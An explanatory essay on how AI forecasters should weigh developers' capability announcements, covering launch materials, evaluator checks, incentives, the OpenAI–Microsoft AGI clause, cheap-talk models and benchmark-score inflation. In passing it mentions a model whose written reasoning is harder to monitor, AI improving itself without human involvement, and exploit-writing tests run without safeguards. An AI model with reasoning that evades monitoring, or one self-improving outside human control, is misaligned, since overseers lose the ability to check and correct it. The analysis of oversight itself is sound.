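# AI capability announcements, product launches and how forecasters should discount them

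## What a capability announcement contains and who checks it

A capability announcement is a public statement by an AI developer, or one of its leaders, about what an AI system can do or soon will. "Developer" means a company that trains the most advanced ("frontier") models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Many announcements come at a launch, the day a developer announces a model as a product, whether or not everyone can use it yet. Others come near a funding round or a share offering. AI forecasters have good reason to listen, since developers see their own systems first, but developers also have something to sell.

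A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming jobs or puzzles, on which people score AI systems. Every test also uses a harness, the software that gives the model the tasks, supplies tools and instructions, and controls what it can remember between steps. The same model can score very differently in two harnesses.

AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI at human level across most intellectual work. It has no agreed scientific definition, as Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, points out. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, and in its most useful form it is a probability distribution. A forecaster might fix a definition of AGI and then give it a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50% by 2034 and 80% by 2050. (Those figures are invented.)

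### Milestones and products before 2023

In July 1958 the US Navy presented the perceptron to reporters in Washington. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, had designed this ancestor of today's neural networks to learn to sort images by strengthening whichever of its internal units had been active. The Office of Naval Research, in its *Digital Computer Newsletter* (1958), credited Rosenblatt with proving the concept of a system that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". At that point he had simulated the perceptron on an IBM 704 computer, and the pilot machine was still "about one year from completion".

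Rosenblatt (1958) made the same claim at the top of an article that summer, but gave more modest figures further down. A perceptron with 100 units on each side, after seeing 100 squares and 100 circles, should classify a new square or circle correctly with probability 0.85. The experimenter forced the right answer on it each time during that training, and without an experimenter this early version drifted towards giving the same answer to everything. The New York Times ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. The Navy was the laboratory's customer and paid for the work, and there was nothing for the public to buy.

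Companies paid for the milestones that followed. IBM built Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in New York in May 1997. Deep Blue ran on a version of the RS/6000 SP, a computer that IBM sold to businesses. After the match, IBM turned down a rematch and retired Deep Blue. IBM also paid for Watson, which beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. It later sold software and services under the Watson name to hospitals and other customers.

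AlphaGo came from DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google owned and financed. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Google had no Go program to sell, but it had a growing business renting out computing power, and two months later it disclosed that AlphaGo had run on chips Google designed.

With ChatGPT, the demonstration and the product became the same thing. OpenAI, whose main financial backer was Microsoft, released the chatbot online for free on 30 November 2022 and began selling a $20 monthly subscription the following February.

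Kasparov and Lee wanted to win, and anyone could see whether they had. A developer launching a model today has no such opponent. It picks the tests, runs most of them itself and publishes the results. ChatGPT added a different check, since anyone could type in a question and judge the answer. But that check works only once the public has access, and only for tasks an ordinary user can judge.

### The parts of a launch

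OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, first for a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the long blog post at the centre of the launch, introduced it as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". ("Aligned" means, roughly, that a model does what its makers and users intend.) The same post contains record scores, demonstrations, a section on safety and a price list. Developers pay $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, where a token is a word or a fragment of one.

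The benchmark table near the end of the post has forty rows and a column for each of six models, but many of the rivals' cells are empty. Many of the test conditions are in seventeen footnotes to the post. OpenAI marks eight of the rows as internal, which makes those tests hard for outsiders to repeat. OpenAI did include an unfavorable result, listing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 well ahead of its own model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

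Alongside the post, the developer publishes a system card, a technical document on how it tested the model, mostly for safety, and what it found. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes some unwelcome findings, such as that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI keeps revising the card. On 22 September, nineteen days after the launch, it corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Few people who read launch-day figures will see later corrections. OpenAI also published a shorter safety overview as a separate post.

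Reporters receive their own version of the announcement. *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) describes a closed press briefing earlier on launch day, a promotional video, and launch materials that OpenAI had sent in advance to Franzen's outlet, VentureBeat. Companies often put such material under embargo, which means reporters may read it early if they promise not to publish before a set hour. This gives reporters time to write but much less time to test anything, and they often have no access to the model.

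OpenAI's announcement also quotes praise from customers, including the legal software company Harvey and the trading firm Jane Street. Jane Street's representative reported top results on "our internal coding benchmarks", which readers can't rerun. Harvey sells a product built on models like the one it praised.

Leaders' remarks in briefings, interviews and social media posts tend to be the least precise part of an announcement. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the Astra briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", but OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, as Business Standard noted in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. A forecaster should record who made a claim and where, because a company may defend its published table of results but treat its president's remark as his own opinion.

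### Five kinds of claim

A single sentence in a launch post can contain different kinds of claims. OpenAI wrote that Astra had scored 98% on a mathematics benchmark, "having already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics". This combines a test result with a claim about research. It helps to separate the two, because evidence that would refute one may have no bearing on the other.

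1. *A measured score.* Astra scored 97.6% (the 98% above, before rounding) on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Another body can show such a claim false by running the same tasks and getting a different number, and evidence that the model had met the answers in training would drain the score of meaning. Outright cheating does happen: Thais cites the Chinese company Baidu, caught in 2015 gaming an image-recognition benchmark whose results it wanted for its marketing. A correct score can also mislead through its conditions, as with the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, where Astra got 99.9% in one harness and 62.7% in another.

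2. *A claimed discovery.* Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, where the best earlier bound was 240. One bad step in the proof would sink this, and an older paper with the same result would make it no discovery. OpenAI published the proof, so mathematicians can look. The word "helped" is harder to test, since that takes a full record of what the people involved contributed.

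3. *A figure about the company's own work.* OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) at its site in Texas, according to Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. An auditor, a court or a leaker could refute that; an ordinary reader has almost no way to. Even if exact, the number measures what went into the model and says little about what the model can do.

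4. *A status declaration*, meaning a claim that AI has reached a named threshold. Brockman's "AGI era" is one. Nobody can refute it until the speaker settles on a definition. OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and on that wording it would be enough to show that people still do most such work better than Astra. But Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

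5. *A dated prediction.* The Astra post has no forecast of future abilities with a date on it, only promises about the rollout, such as access for subscribers "over the coming days". The Navy's 1958 estimate of one year to a working perceptron is a better specimen. The calendar refutes a dated prediction, provided the speaker named both a deadline and an event that outsiders would recognise.

Sorting claims into sound ones and hype is too blunt for forecasting. Thais defines AI hype as any performance claim, capability narrative or system description without empirical or rigorous theoretical support, and by "empirical support" she means reproducible research whose results hold outside the original experiment. That is a reasonable standard for a scientific paper, but on launch day nearly every claim fails it, including claims that later turn out to be true. A forecaster using it would put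 a proof that nobody has yet checked in the same category as a slogan about an era.

### The outside checkers

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a developer to get such claims, or the model itself, approved before launch. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American review Brockman cited for Astra is voluntary and explicitly carries no power to approve models before release, and that Europe has no pre-release check. A handful of organisations do most of the independent evaluation, in which a body other than the developer runs the test and sets its conditions.

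- ARC Prize is a non-profit foundation that makes the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, keeps some of the puzzles out of public view and runs models on them itself.
- Epoch AI is a research institute that maintains FrontierMath and tracks long-run trends in AI ability and computing power.
- METR, a non-profit in California, estimates how long a task a model can complete on its own, measured by the time a skilled person would need for it.
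- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, often before release and by agreement with the developer.
- Artificial Analysis is a company that puts models from many developers through the same battery of tests and publishes a combined index.

Outside evaluators set their own test conditions, but they need the developer's permission to test a model that is not yet public, and their words can end up in its advertising. OpenAI's launch post quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling Astra "the best model we've ever tested", and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI on the end of one era and the start of another. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on ARC Prize's own site, gives a fuller account. It reports the results from both harnesses and describes Astra as a step change, but adds that ARC Prize is "not claiming that it is AGI".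 ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, while its puzzles have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations people face.

The correction was public, and the independent software developer Simon Willison gave both of Astra's scores in his note on the launch and called OpenAI's benchmarks "self-reported". Much of the press carried only the higher score. The Next Web later admitted, in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, that its launch coverage had set Astra's 99.9% beside an older model's 7.8% without mentioning that the two scores came from different harnesses. Readers usually see the headline figure first, and an outside check helps only those who also read it.

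### The forecaster's question

If the forecaster believed on the morning of 3 September that there was a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, what should her estimate be by that evening?

A forecaster can go wrong by trusting an announcement too much. In 2017 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said of self-driving cars that "we can realize this vision right now" (quoted by Thais). Anyone who changed a forecast to match his claim expected self-driving cars years too early.

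Forecasters can also discount announcements too much. Before ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, its staff expected that even an AI able to solve the puzzles might need far more moves than a person. They were careful and had no model to sell, but the gap they had expected to last was gone within six months. Astra, in the more generous of the two harnesses, used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. A forecaster who dismissed the whole Astra launch as marketing would have missed that result.

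How far an announcement should move a forecaster's timeline depends on what kind of claim it makes, who has checked it, and how likely the company would have been to say the same thing if AGI were still decades away. The last of these is harder to judge from outside the company.

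## What developers gain from a claim, and why claims cluster around launches

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is only slightly better than its last one. Whether the developer calls it a breakthrough depends on what it gains if people believe the claim and what it loses if they find out it was exaggerated, and both vary with the audience.

### Six audiences

Customers bring in money soonest, because a firm that believes a claim on launch day can start paying for the model that afternoon. Within days, it can also find out whether the model does the firm's own work any better. The programmer behind the newsletter Tech Trenches writes code with one vendor's model, reviews it with another's, and promises to switch "the moment the bill or the quality moves". Vendors risk losing customers like that if they exaggerate about everyday tasks. These customers are a weaker check on qualities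 they can't easily see, such as the security of a model's code. When the security company Endor Labs tested this for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the model scored 19% in one coding tool and 29% in another, results that could be quoted for or against it.

Investors have far more money at stake. *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that they valued Anthropic at $183 billion when Fortune profiled it in December 2025, and at $965 billion after a $65 billion funding round in May 2026. Sales in May were running at $47 billion a year, so investors were paying about twenty times annual revenue, mostly for what they expected the company to become. A claim that raised the valuation by 1% would have been worth nearly $10 billion to shareholders.

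An exaggeration can take years to hurt a company with investors. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promises about AGI sustain investment for longer than ordinary technology hype because they concern a future too distant and vague for anyone to check now. The argument is theoretical, draws on statements by industry leaders, and doesn't measure whether money follows the claims. It applies much better to a promise to transform civilisation than to a benchmark score or a prediction with a date two years off. Exaggeration becomes riskier once a company sells shares to the public, since American investors can sue over false statements of fact.

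Impressive claims help developers recruit. A researcher choosing between developers wants to work on the best models and usually takes part of the pay in shares, so a claim can make both the job and the pay look better. New employees soon see the internal results, so they probably stop believing an exaggeration sooner than anyone else does, but those who hold shares have little reason to expose it in public.

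A claim that impresses rivals can backfire. OpenAI reportedly declared an internal "code red" in December 2025 after Google's Gemini 3 beat its models on benchmarks, so Google's scores may have made a competitor work harder. A strong claim helps a developer more by drawing away a rival's customers and backers. Garfinkle mentions speculation that if Anthropic listed its shares first, investors would have less appetite for OpenAI's. Rivals are also best equipped to catch an exaggeration, since they can run the same tests within hours of a launch, but they have their own models to sell.

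Critics disagree about how developers use strong claims to influence governments. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it talks up danger to win rules that would slow its competitors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that Anthropic rejects the charge. Belsunces Gonçalves accuses the industry of nearly the opposite, using AGI to make regulation look obsolete. Each accusation could be true of a different company. But if strong claims can be used either to encourage regulation or to prevent it, a forecaster can't tell from a claim's strength which the speaker wanted. A company also has a reason to understate what its model can do, because a government that believes the model is dangerous may restrict it.

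Suppliers need to believe a claim early, because they build data centres years before the revenue arrives. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft. Some suppliers also own part of their customers. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, planned to invest $30 billion in OpenAI in three instalments, according to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026), citing The Information. If OpenAI exaggerated, Nvidia would gain on its stake in OpenAI and on future orders until someone noticed, and then lose on both. Nvidia's praise for a model that OpenAI trained on its chips is therefore not an independent opinion.

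### The AGI terms in the Microsoft contract

Microsoft has been OpenAI's supplier, investor, customer and rival, and for almost seven years the two companies tied part of their contract to the arrival of AGI.

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI wrote that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's nonprofit board, then six people, would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that the new system would then fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. The board would apply the Charter's broad definition of AGI. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares this arrangement with catastrophe bonds, which pay out after disasters such as hurricanes. Vague triggers led to years of litigation over those bonds, and the industry moved to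 triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a named place.

OpenAI and Microsoft tried a more concrete definition of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report on an undisclosed 2023 agreement, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in all. That is easier to check than the Charter's wording, though someone would still have had to judge whether a system was able to earn the money before it had done so. It also measures the wrong thing for a forecaster, because a company could reach $100 billion with useful but limited software and many customers, or build human-level AI and lose money on it.

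OpenAI had a good reason to declare that it had reached AGI. It paid Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, according to Reuters, and those payments would essentially end once it did. OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would decide too soon (Fortune, 2025).

Microsoft (2025) announced new terms with OpenAI on 28 October. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would now have to verify it, so OpenAI could no longer benefit under the contract from a declaration alone. The revenue share would last until the panel verified AGI, although OpenAI could spread the payments over a longer period. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Its exclusive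 right to sell access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud would last until AGI.

Another contract, reported in February 2026, may have tied funding for OpenAI to reaching AGI. Reuters reported that Amazon was negotiating to invest $15 billion at once and a further $35 billion if OpenAI went public or reached an AGI milestone. When the terms appeared in a securities filing, the milestone was blacked out, and GeekWire describes the idea that it concerns AGI as speculation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the company wasn't making new deals that stop when AGI arrives, but this doesn't rule out a deal that pays out at that point.

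Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) said OpenAI's payments would now run through 2030, at the same percentage and up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still lasted through 2032 but was no longer exclusive. The announcement didn't mention AGI. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) took the wording to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Brockman confirmed this on 3 September, at the same briefing where he welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". He told them there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

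Tech Trenches counts 129 days between the amended contract and the welcome, and suggests reading the two dates together. The amendment removed one motive for exaggerating, because Brockman could no longer free OpenAI from its payments to Microsoft by saying that AGI had arrived. But it also removed the risk that a panel of experts would contradict him, or that he would start a fight with Microsoft, which owned about 27% of OpenAI. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for a statement that carries no direct penalty for the speaker, whether it is true or false.

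### How much a biased speaker can convey

Cheap talk from an interested party can still be informative, as Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission*. They modelled a speaker who knows something the listener doesn't and wants the listener to overestimate it somewhat. How much the listener learns depends on how far apart their interests are.

In the simplest version, a new model has a true strength between 0 and 1, and before the developer speaks, the forecaster considers every value equally likely. The developer knows the strength and can send any message without penalty. The forecaster then makes an estimate and wants it to be exactly right, while the developer wants it to be too high by an amount b, called the bias. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the distance between the estimate and the value that side wants, so the developer doesn't want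 unlimited exaggeration. If b = 0.1 and the model's strength is 0.5, the developer wants the forecaster to estimate 0.6.

The developer can't credibly report an exact number, because it would inflate the report further to offset any fixed discount. If the forecaster took reports at face value, the developer with strength 0.5 would report 0.6. If the forecaster expected this and subtracted 0.1, the developer would do better to report 0.7, and if the forecaster subtracted 0.2, the developer would report 0.8.

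Vaguer messages can. Suppose the developer says only "weak" or "strong", and switches between them at some cutoff c. On hearing "weak", the forecaster estimates the middle of the lower range, c/2. On hearing "strong", she estimates the middle of the upper range, (1 + c)/2. The arrangement holds only if a developer exactly at the cutoff doesn't care which word it uses. Otherwise developers just on one side of the cutoff would switch to the other word. So its preferred estimate, c + b, has to lie halfway between the forecaster's two estimates:

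c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = c/2 + 1/4, which gives c = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the forecaster estimates 0.15 after hearing "weak" and 0.65 after hearing "strong". A developer with strength 0.2 wants her to believe 0.3. The first estimate is 0.15 too low for the developer and the second is 0.35 too high, so it says "weak" out of self-interest.

Wolitzky (2024) derives the general equation for the cutoffs in *Lecture 4*. Using a mirrored version of the model in which the listener has the bias, Dean (2017) shows in *Cheap Talk* that N messages are possible only if 2b × N × (N − 1) is less than 1, where b is the bias. Three messages therefore require a bias below 1/12, or about 0.083, and two require a bias below 1/4. The last column of the table shows the share of the forecaster's initial uncertainty, measured as variance, that the message removes.

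| Bias b | Most messages possible | Cutoffs | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

At b = 0.1, one word from a speaker with a known bias still removes nearly two thirds of the uncertainty. The developer says "strong" 70% of the time, which raises the estimate only from 0.5 to 0.65, and "weak" 30% of the time, which lowers it from 0.5 to 0.15. An admission against interest therefore warrants a larger update than a boast. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic once published such an admission. It asked sixteen of its technical staff whether Claude Opus 4.6, with better supporting software, would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. After follow-up questions, none of them thought so.

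The developer doesn't profit on average from a bias that everyone knows about. The forecaster's estimates still average 0.5, the true average. Exaggeration only makes the developer's good news less informative, and in the model the developer would be better off if it could commit to honesty. Exaggeration helps the developer only if some listeners fail to discount it, as some surely do at real launches. The theory also doesn't guarantee that claims will be informative. There is always another equilibrium, known as babbling, in which the speaker says anything and the listener ignores it all. Crawford and Sobel argued informally that people would tend towards the most informative equilibrium, but an audience that has heard too many boasts could end up in the babbling one instead.

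The result depends heavily on the assumption that the developer wants people to overestimate by a moderate amount. This is plausible for customers, because a firm that buys a model for work the model can't do will complain and leave. But an investor either buys the shares or doesn't, and the company always prefers that she buy. Wolitzky notes that when a speaker always wants the same answer to a yes-or-no choice, no cheap-talk equilibrium conveys any information. The same sentence in a launch post might therefore be informative to customers but not to investors.

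Comparisons can be informative even when a seller cares only about making a sale. Wolitzky describes a result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which such a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. Saying "my goods are excellent" carries no information. But the seller has no reason to lie about which good is better, and in the worked example, saying which one is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A developer makes this kind of claim when it describes its new model as much better at coding and only a little better at writing, at least if it earns about the same from either use.

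Much of a launch isn't cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker may withhold information but can't lie about it. A benchmark table is closer to verifiable disclosure. Printing a false score on a test that others can run would be reckless, but leaving out a row is easy, so forecasters should look for missing rows. Tech Trenches points to one in the Astra launch. Neither the announcement nor the system card included Astra's result on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, a description close to the wording of the Charter. The newsletter rightly adds that the omission doesn't disprove AGI, since OpenAI may have had a mundane reason for it. The omission is still worth asking OpenAI about, because its president had just announced the AGI era.

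### What developers know early

Developers' incentives matter because developers usually know what their new models can do some months before forecasters do. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's system card. The public first saw it on 14 March 2023. For about seven months, OpenAI's staff and some people at Microsoft knew roughly what the next generation could do, while outsiders were arguing about a weaker model. In July 2025 OpenAI said that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and that it didn't plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Unreleased models are routine enough that the October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI has a category for models "intended for internal deployment or research only".

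Developers also see how their own staff use the models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, and that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Outsiders could not measure either figure. The company could also see how much of the extra code was useful, which is harder to express as a number.

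This advantage doesn't extend far into the future. A developer may know what its next model can do and have early results from the one after, but it can't have seen a model that it will train in 2029. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that he was looking at "a technological trend" when he put the chance that an AI system would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 above 60%. Outsiders can extend a trend too, though Clark may have had a few more months of data, which is worth something. Forecasters should give his inside knowledge more weight when he describes Anthropic in 2026 than when he describes the world in 2028.

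### Testing the timing

Many people suspect that developers time their boldest claims to help sell a product or raise money. The table lists some pairs of dates that critics could cite.

| Claim | Date | Nearby event | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sparks of AGI", a paper by Microsoft researchers on an early GPT-4 | 22 March 2023 | Launch of GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 8 days after |
| "When AI builds itself", an Anthropic essay | 4 June 2026 | Anthropic's draft share filing | 1 June 2026 | 3 days after |
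| The same essay | 4 June 2026 | Launch of Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 5 days before |
| OpenAI's claim to have built an "automated research intern" | 6 September 2026 | Launch of GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 days after |

The June dates attracted the most comment. Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. Three days later it published the essay, which warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without people and argued for a conditional, industry-wide pause. Nolan reported that the timing was "raising some eyebrows". She placed the filing in the week before the essay, but Garfinkle's article, dated Monday 1 June, shows that both happened in the same week.

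Claims can fall close to launches by chance. If "close" means within seven days before or after, each launch has a 15-day window, including launch day. For a developer with 12 launches a year and no overlapping windows, these cover 12 × 15 = 180 days out of 365, so a claim published on a random day would fall close to a launch 49% of the time. The figure drops if launches bunch together, because their windows overlap. With 12 launches on random dates, it averages about 40%.

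Anthropic launched new Claude models on six days in 2025: 24 February, 22 May, 5 August, 29 September, 15 October and 24 November. Their 15-day windows don't overlap, so they cover 90 days, or 25% of the year. That share depends on what counts as a launch. Including new apps, features and price changes would fill most of the calendar, and including funding rounds and share filings, as critics of the June essay did, would fill even more. Twelve launches and four funding rounds or share filings would cover 66% of the year if none of their windows overlapped.

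The "Sparks" paper shows how much depends on which event counts as the launch. It came out eight days after GPT-4, just outside the window. But Microsoft had announced its Copilot assistant for Office on 16 March, and the paper qualifies if that was the launch, because the gap is then six days. A critic who picks the event after seeing the dates will nearly always find one that fits. Axios went further and called an Anthropic research agenda "a positioning play" ahead of "whatever model upgrade lands next". Anthropic launches models every month or two, so an upgrade would have followed soon whenever the agenda was published.

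The table can't show that developers time their claims, because it includes only entries whose dates were close and leaves out every claim that a developer made in a quiet month. Tech Trenches concedes that its dates for OpenAI are "a sequence, not a motive", yet also writes that "the dates carry the weight" of its argument. The dates are weak support for that argument when the base rate is somewhere between a quarter and a half.

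A fair test of whether claims cluster around launches would start with a list of one developer's major claims over a year or two, made by someone who hadn't looked at the launch dates. Suppose ten of 20 claims fell within a week of a launch. If the developer had six launches a year, ten or more would fall that close by chance only about 1% of the time, so the result would be good evidence of clustering. With 12 well-spaced launches a year, about ten would be expected by chance.

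Even a clear excess of claims around launches wouldn't prove that developers time them strategically, because results tend to be ready when models are. A developer runs its full set of tests on the finished model, and it can hardly publish scores for a model it hasn't announced. Its engineers also have time to write about the model only once it is done. These reasons explain the timing of benchmark scores and system cards, which would appear at launch even if nobody at the company cared about publicity, but they work less well for essays, status declarations and predictions about 2028, which a company could publish at any time.

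The evidence about Anthropic's motives for the June essay is mixed. Clark described the motive as "Tell the whole story", and some evidence supports him. The research agenda that Axios described came out in May 2026, before the share filing, and committed Anthropic to publishing more detail on how AI tools had sped up its own work. The essay fulfilled that commitment. But Anthropic also raised $65 billion in May, and the commitment did not require it to publish in the week of the share filing.

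Delays offer a better way to tell the two explanations apart. When a developer postpones a model, both explanations predict that its benchmark scores will be delayed too, but the developer could still publish an essay about the future of AI on schedule. If such essays were regularly postponed along with the products, that would be much stronger evidence of strategic timing than any number of claims published close to launches.

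## How a launch-day score is produced

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 100.0% on the original test and 39.0% on a version that OpenAI built with flaws from June to August 2026. Both figures may be accurate, but the opening paragraph of the launch post gives only the 100%.

Before publishing a launch-day score, the developer chooses the test, model version, harness, reasoning effort, number of runs and rival models to show for comparison. Any one of these choices can change a score by more than the gap between two competing models.

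### The test and the model version

OpenAI built the newer ExploitBench because Astra might have seen the older flaws during training. It uses 20 flaws, all in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and OpenAI warns that some may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. The drop from 100% to 39% therefore doesn't measure how much Astra had memorised. With only 20 tasks, the standard error would be √(0.39 × 0.61 / 20), or about 11 percentage points, if they were independent trials.

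Developers also choose between tests of the same broad skill. To measure how well models handle long texts, OpenAI's table uses MRCR, the company's own test of finding particular items in a very long conversation. At one length, Astra scored 100%, up from 91.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. The Next Web reported that Artificial Analysis, which tested reasoning across long documents instead, found Astra worse than Sol. Both results can be right, but the launch post includes only OpenAI's.

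A developer may also have paid for the test. Vellum, which sells tools for building AI products, reports Epoch AI's disclosure that OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. No rival had the same chance to study the problems, though this doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them.

The model in the test may not be the one that customers get. OpenAI ran ExploitBench without the safeguards that make the public product refuse to write working attacks. Customers can't reproduce the 100% score, although the unrestricted score is more useful to a forecaster who wants to know what the model can do. On two other tests, the scores listed for Anthropic's Fable models come from Mythos, which is Fable with fewer safeguards.

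### Harness and reasoning effort

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize itself measured both of Astra's scores, 62.7% in its Standard harness and 99.9% in what it calls the Provider Adapter. The gap comes from the test conditions, not from dishonesty.

In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to test what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it.

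Astra's score depended far more on the harness than on reasoning effort. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. The Next Web points out that the adapter relies on documented features that any OpenAI customer can use, so the higher score is relevant to someone building a product.

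Astra's 99.9% is misleading when listed next to scores from the Standard harness. OpenAI's table puts it beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which both come from that harness. Astra got 62.7% there. Opus 5 also does better with a better harness, and The Next Web reports that it cleared every level in one that Nvidia built.

OpenAI already had a fairer comparison with Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), posted five weeks before the launch, describes giving Sol the same two features, preserved reasoning and compaction. If the tripling applied to Sol's 7.8%, its score would have been about 23%. Astra scores much higher than Sol in either harness, so OpenAI didn't need the mismatched comparison to show large progress.

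The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI notes that the scores in its table are "the maximum at any effort". In the Provider Adapter, Astra got 98.6% at the highest effort and 99.9% two levels lower. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that the draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave the score as 98.6%. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* carried that figure on launch day, but the published post gave 99.9%. Both figures match runs by ARC Prize, so OpenAI probably switched from one run to the other.

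In the run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6%, ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. The two best-known ARC-AGI-3 results in OpenAI's post therefore come from different runs.

### The arithmetic of the best run

Models pick their words partly at random, so the same model in the same harness gets a slightly different score each time. Suppose its scores are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 2 points. A single run has a 93.3% chance of scoring below 63%, so the chance that ten runs all score below 63% is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. A developer that runs the test ten times and publishes the best result will therefore report a score above 63% about half the time.

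On average, the best of n runs exceeds the mean by σ × e(n), where σ is the standard deviation and

e(n) = ∫ z × n × φ(z) × Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz.

Here φ(z) is the density of the standard normal distribution at z, Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that the other n − 1 runs all fall below z, and the factor n accounts for the fact that any of the runs could be the best.

| Runs | e(n) | Average excess when σ is 2 points |
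|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |

Most of the benefit comes early. Ten runs add 3.1 points, and another ninety add only 1.9 more.

Reporting only the best run distorts comparisons between models most. Suppose a developer reports the best of ten runs for its own model but a single run for an equally good rival. The rival scores higher only if its run is the best of all eleven, a one-in-eleven chance. The developer's model therefore appears to win 91% of the time, and it scores 3.1 points higher on average.

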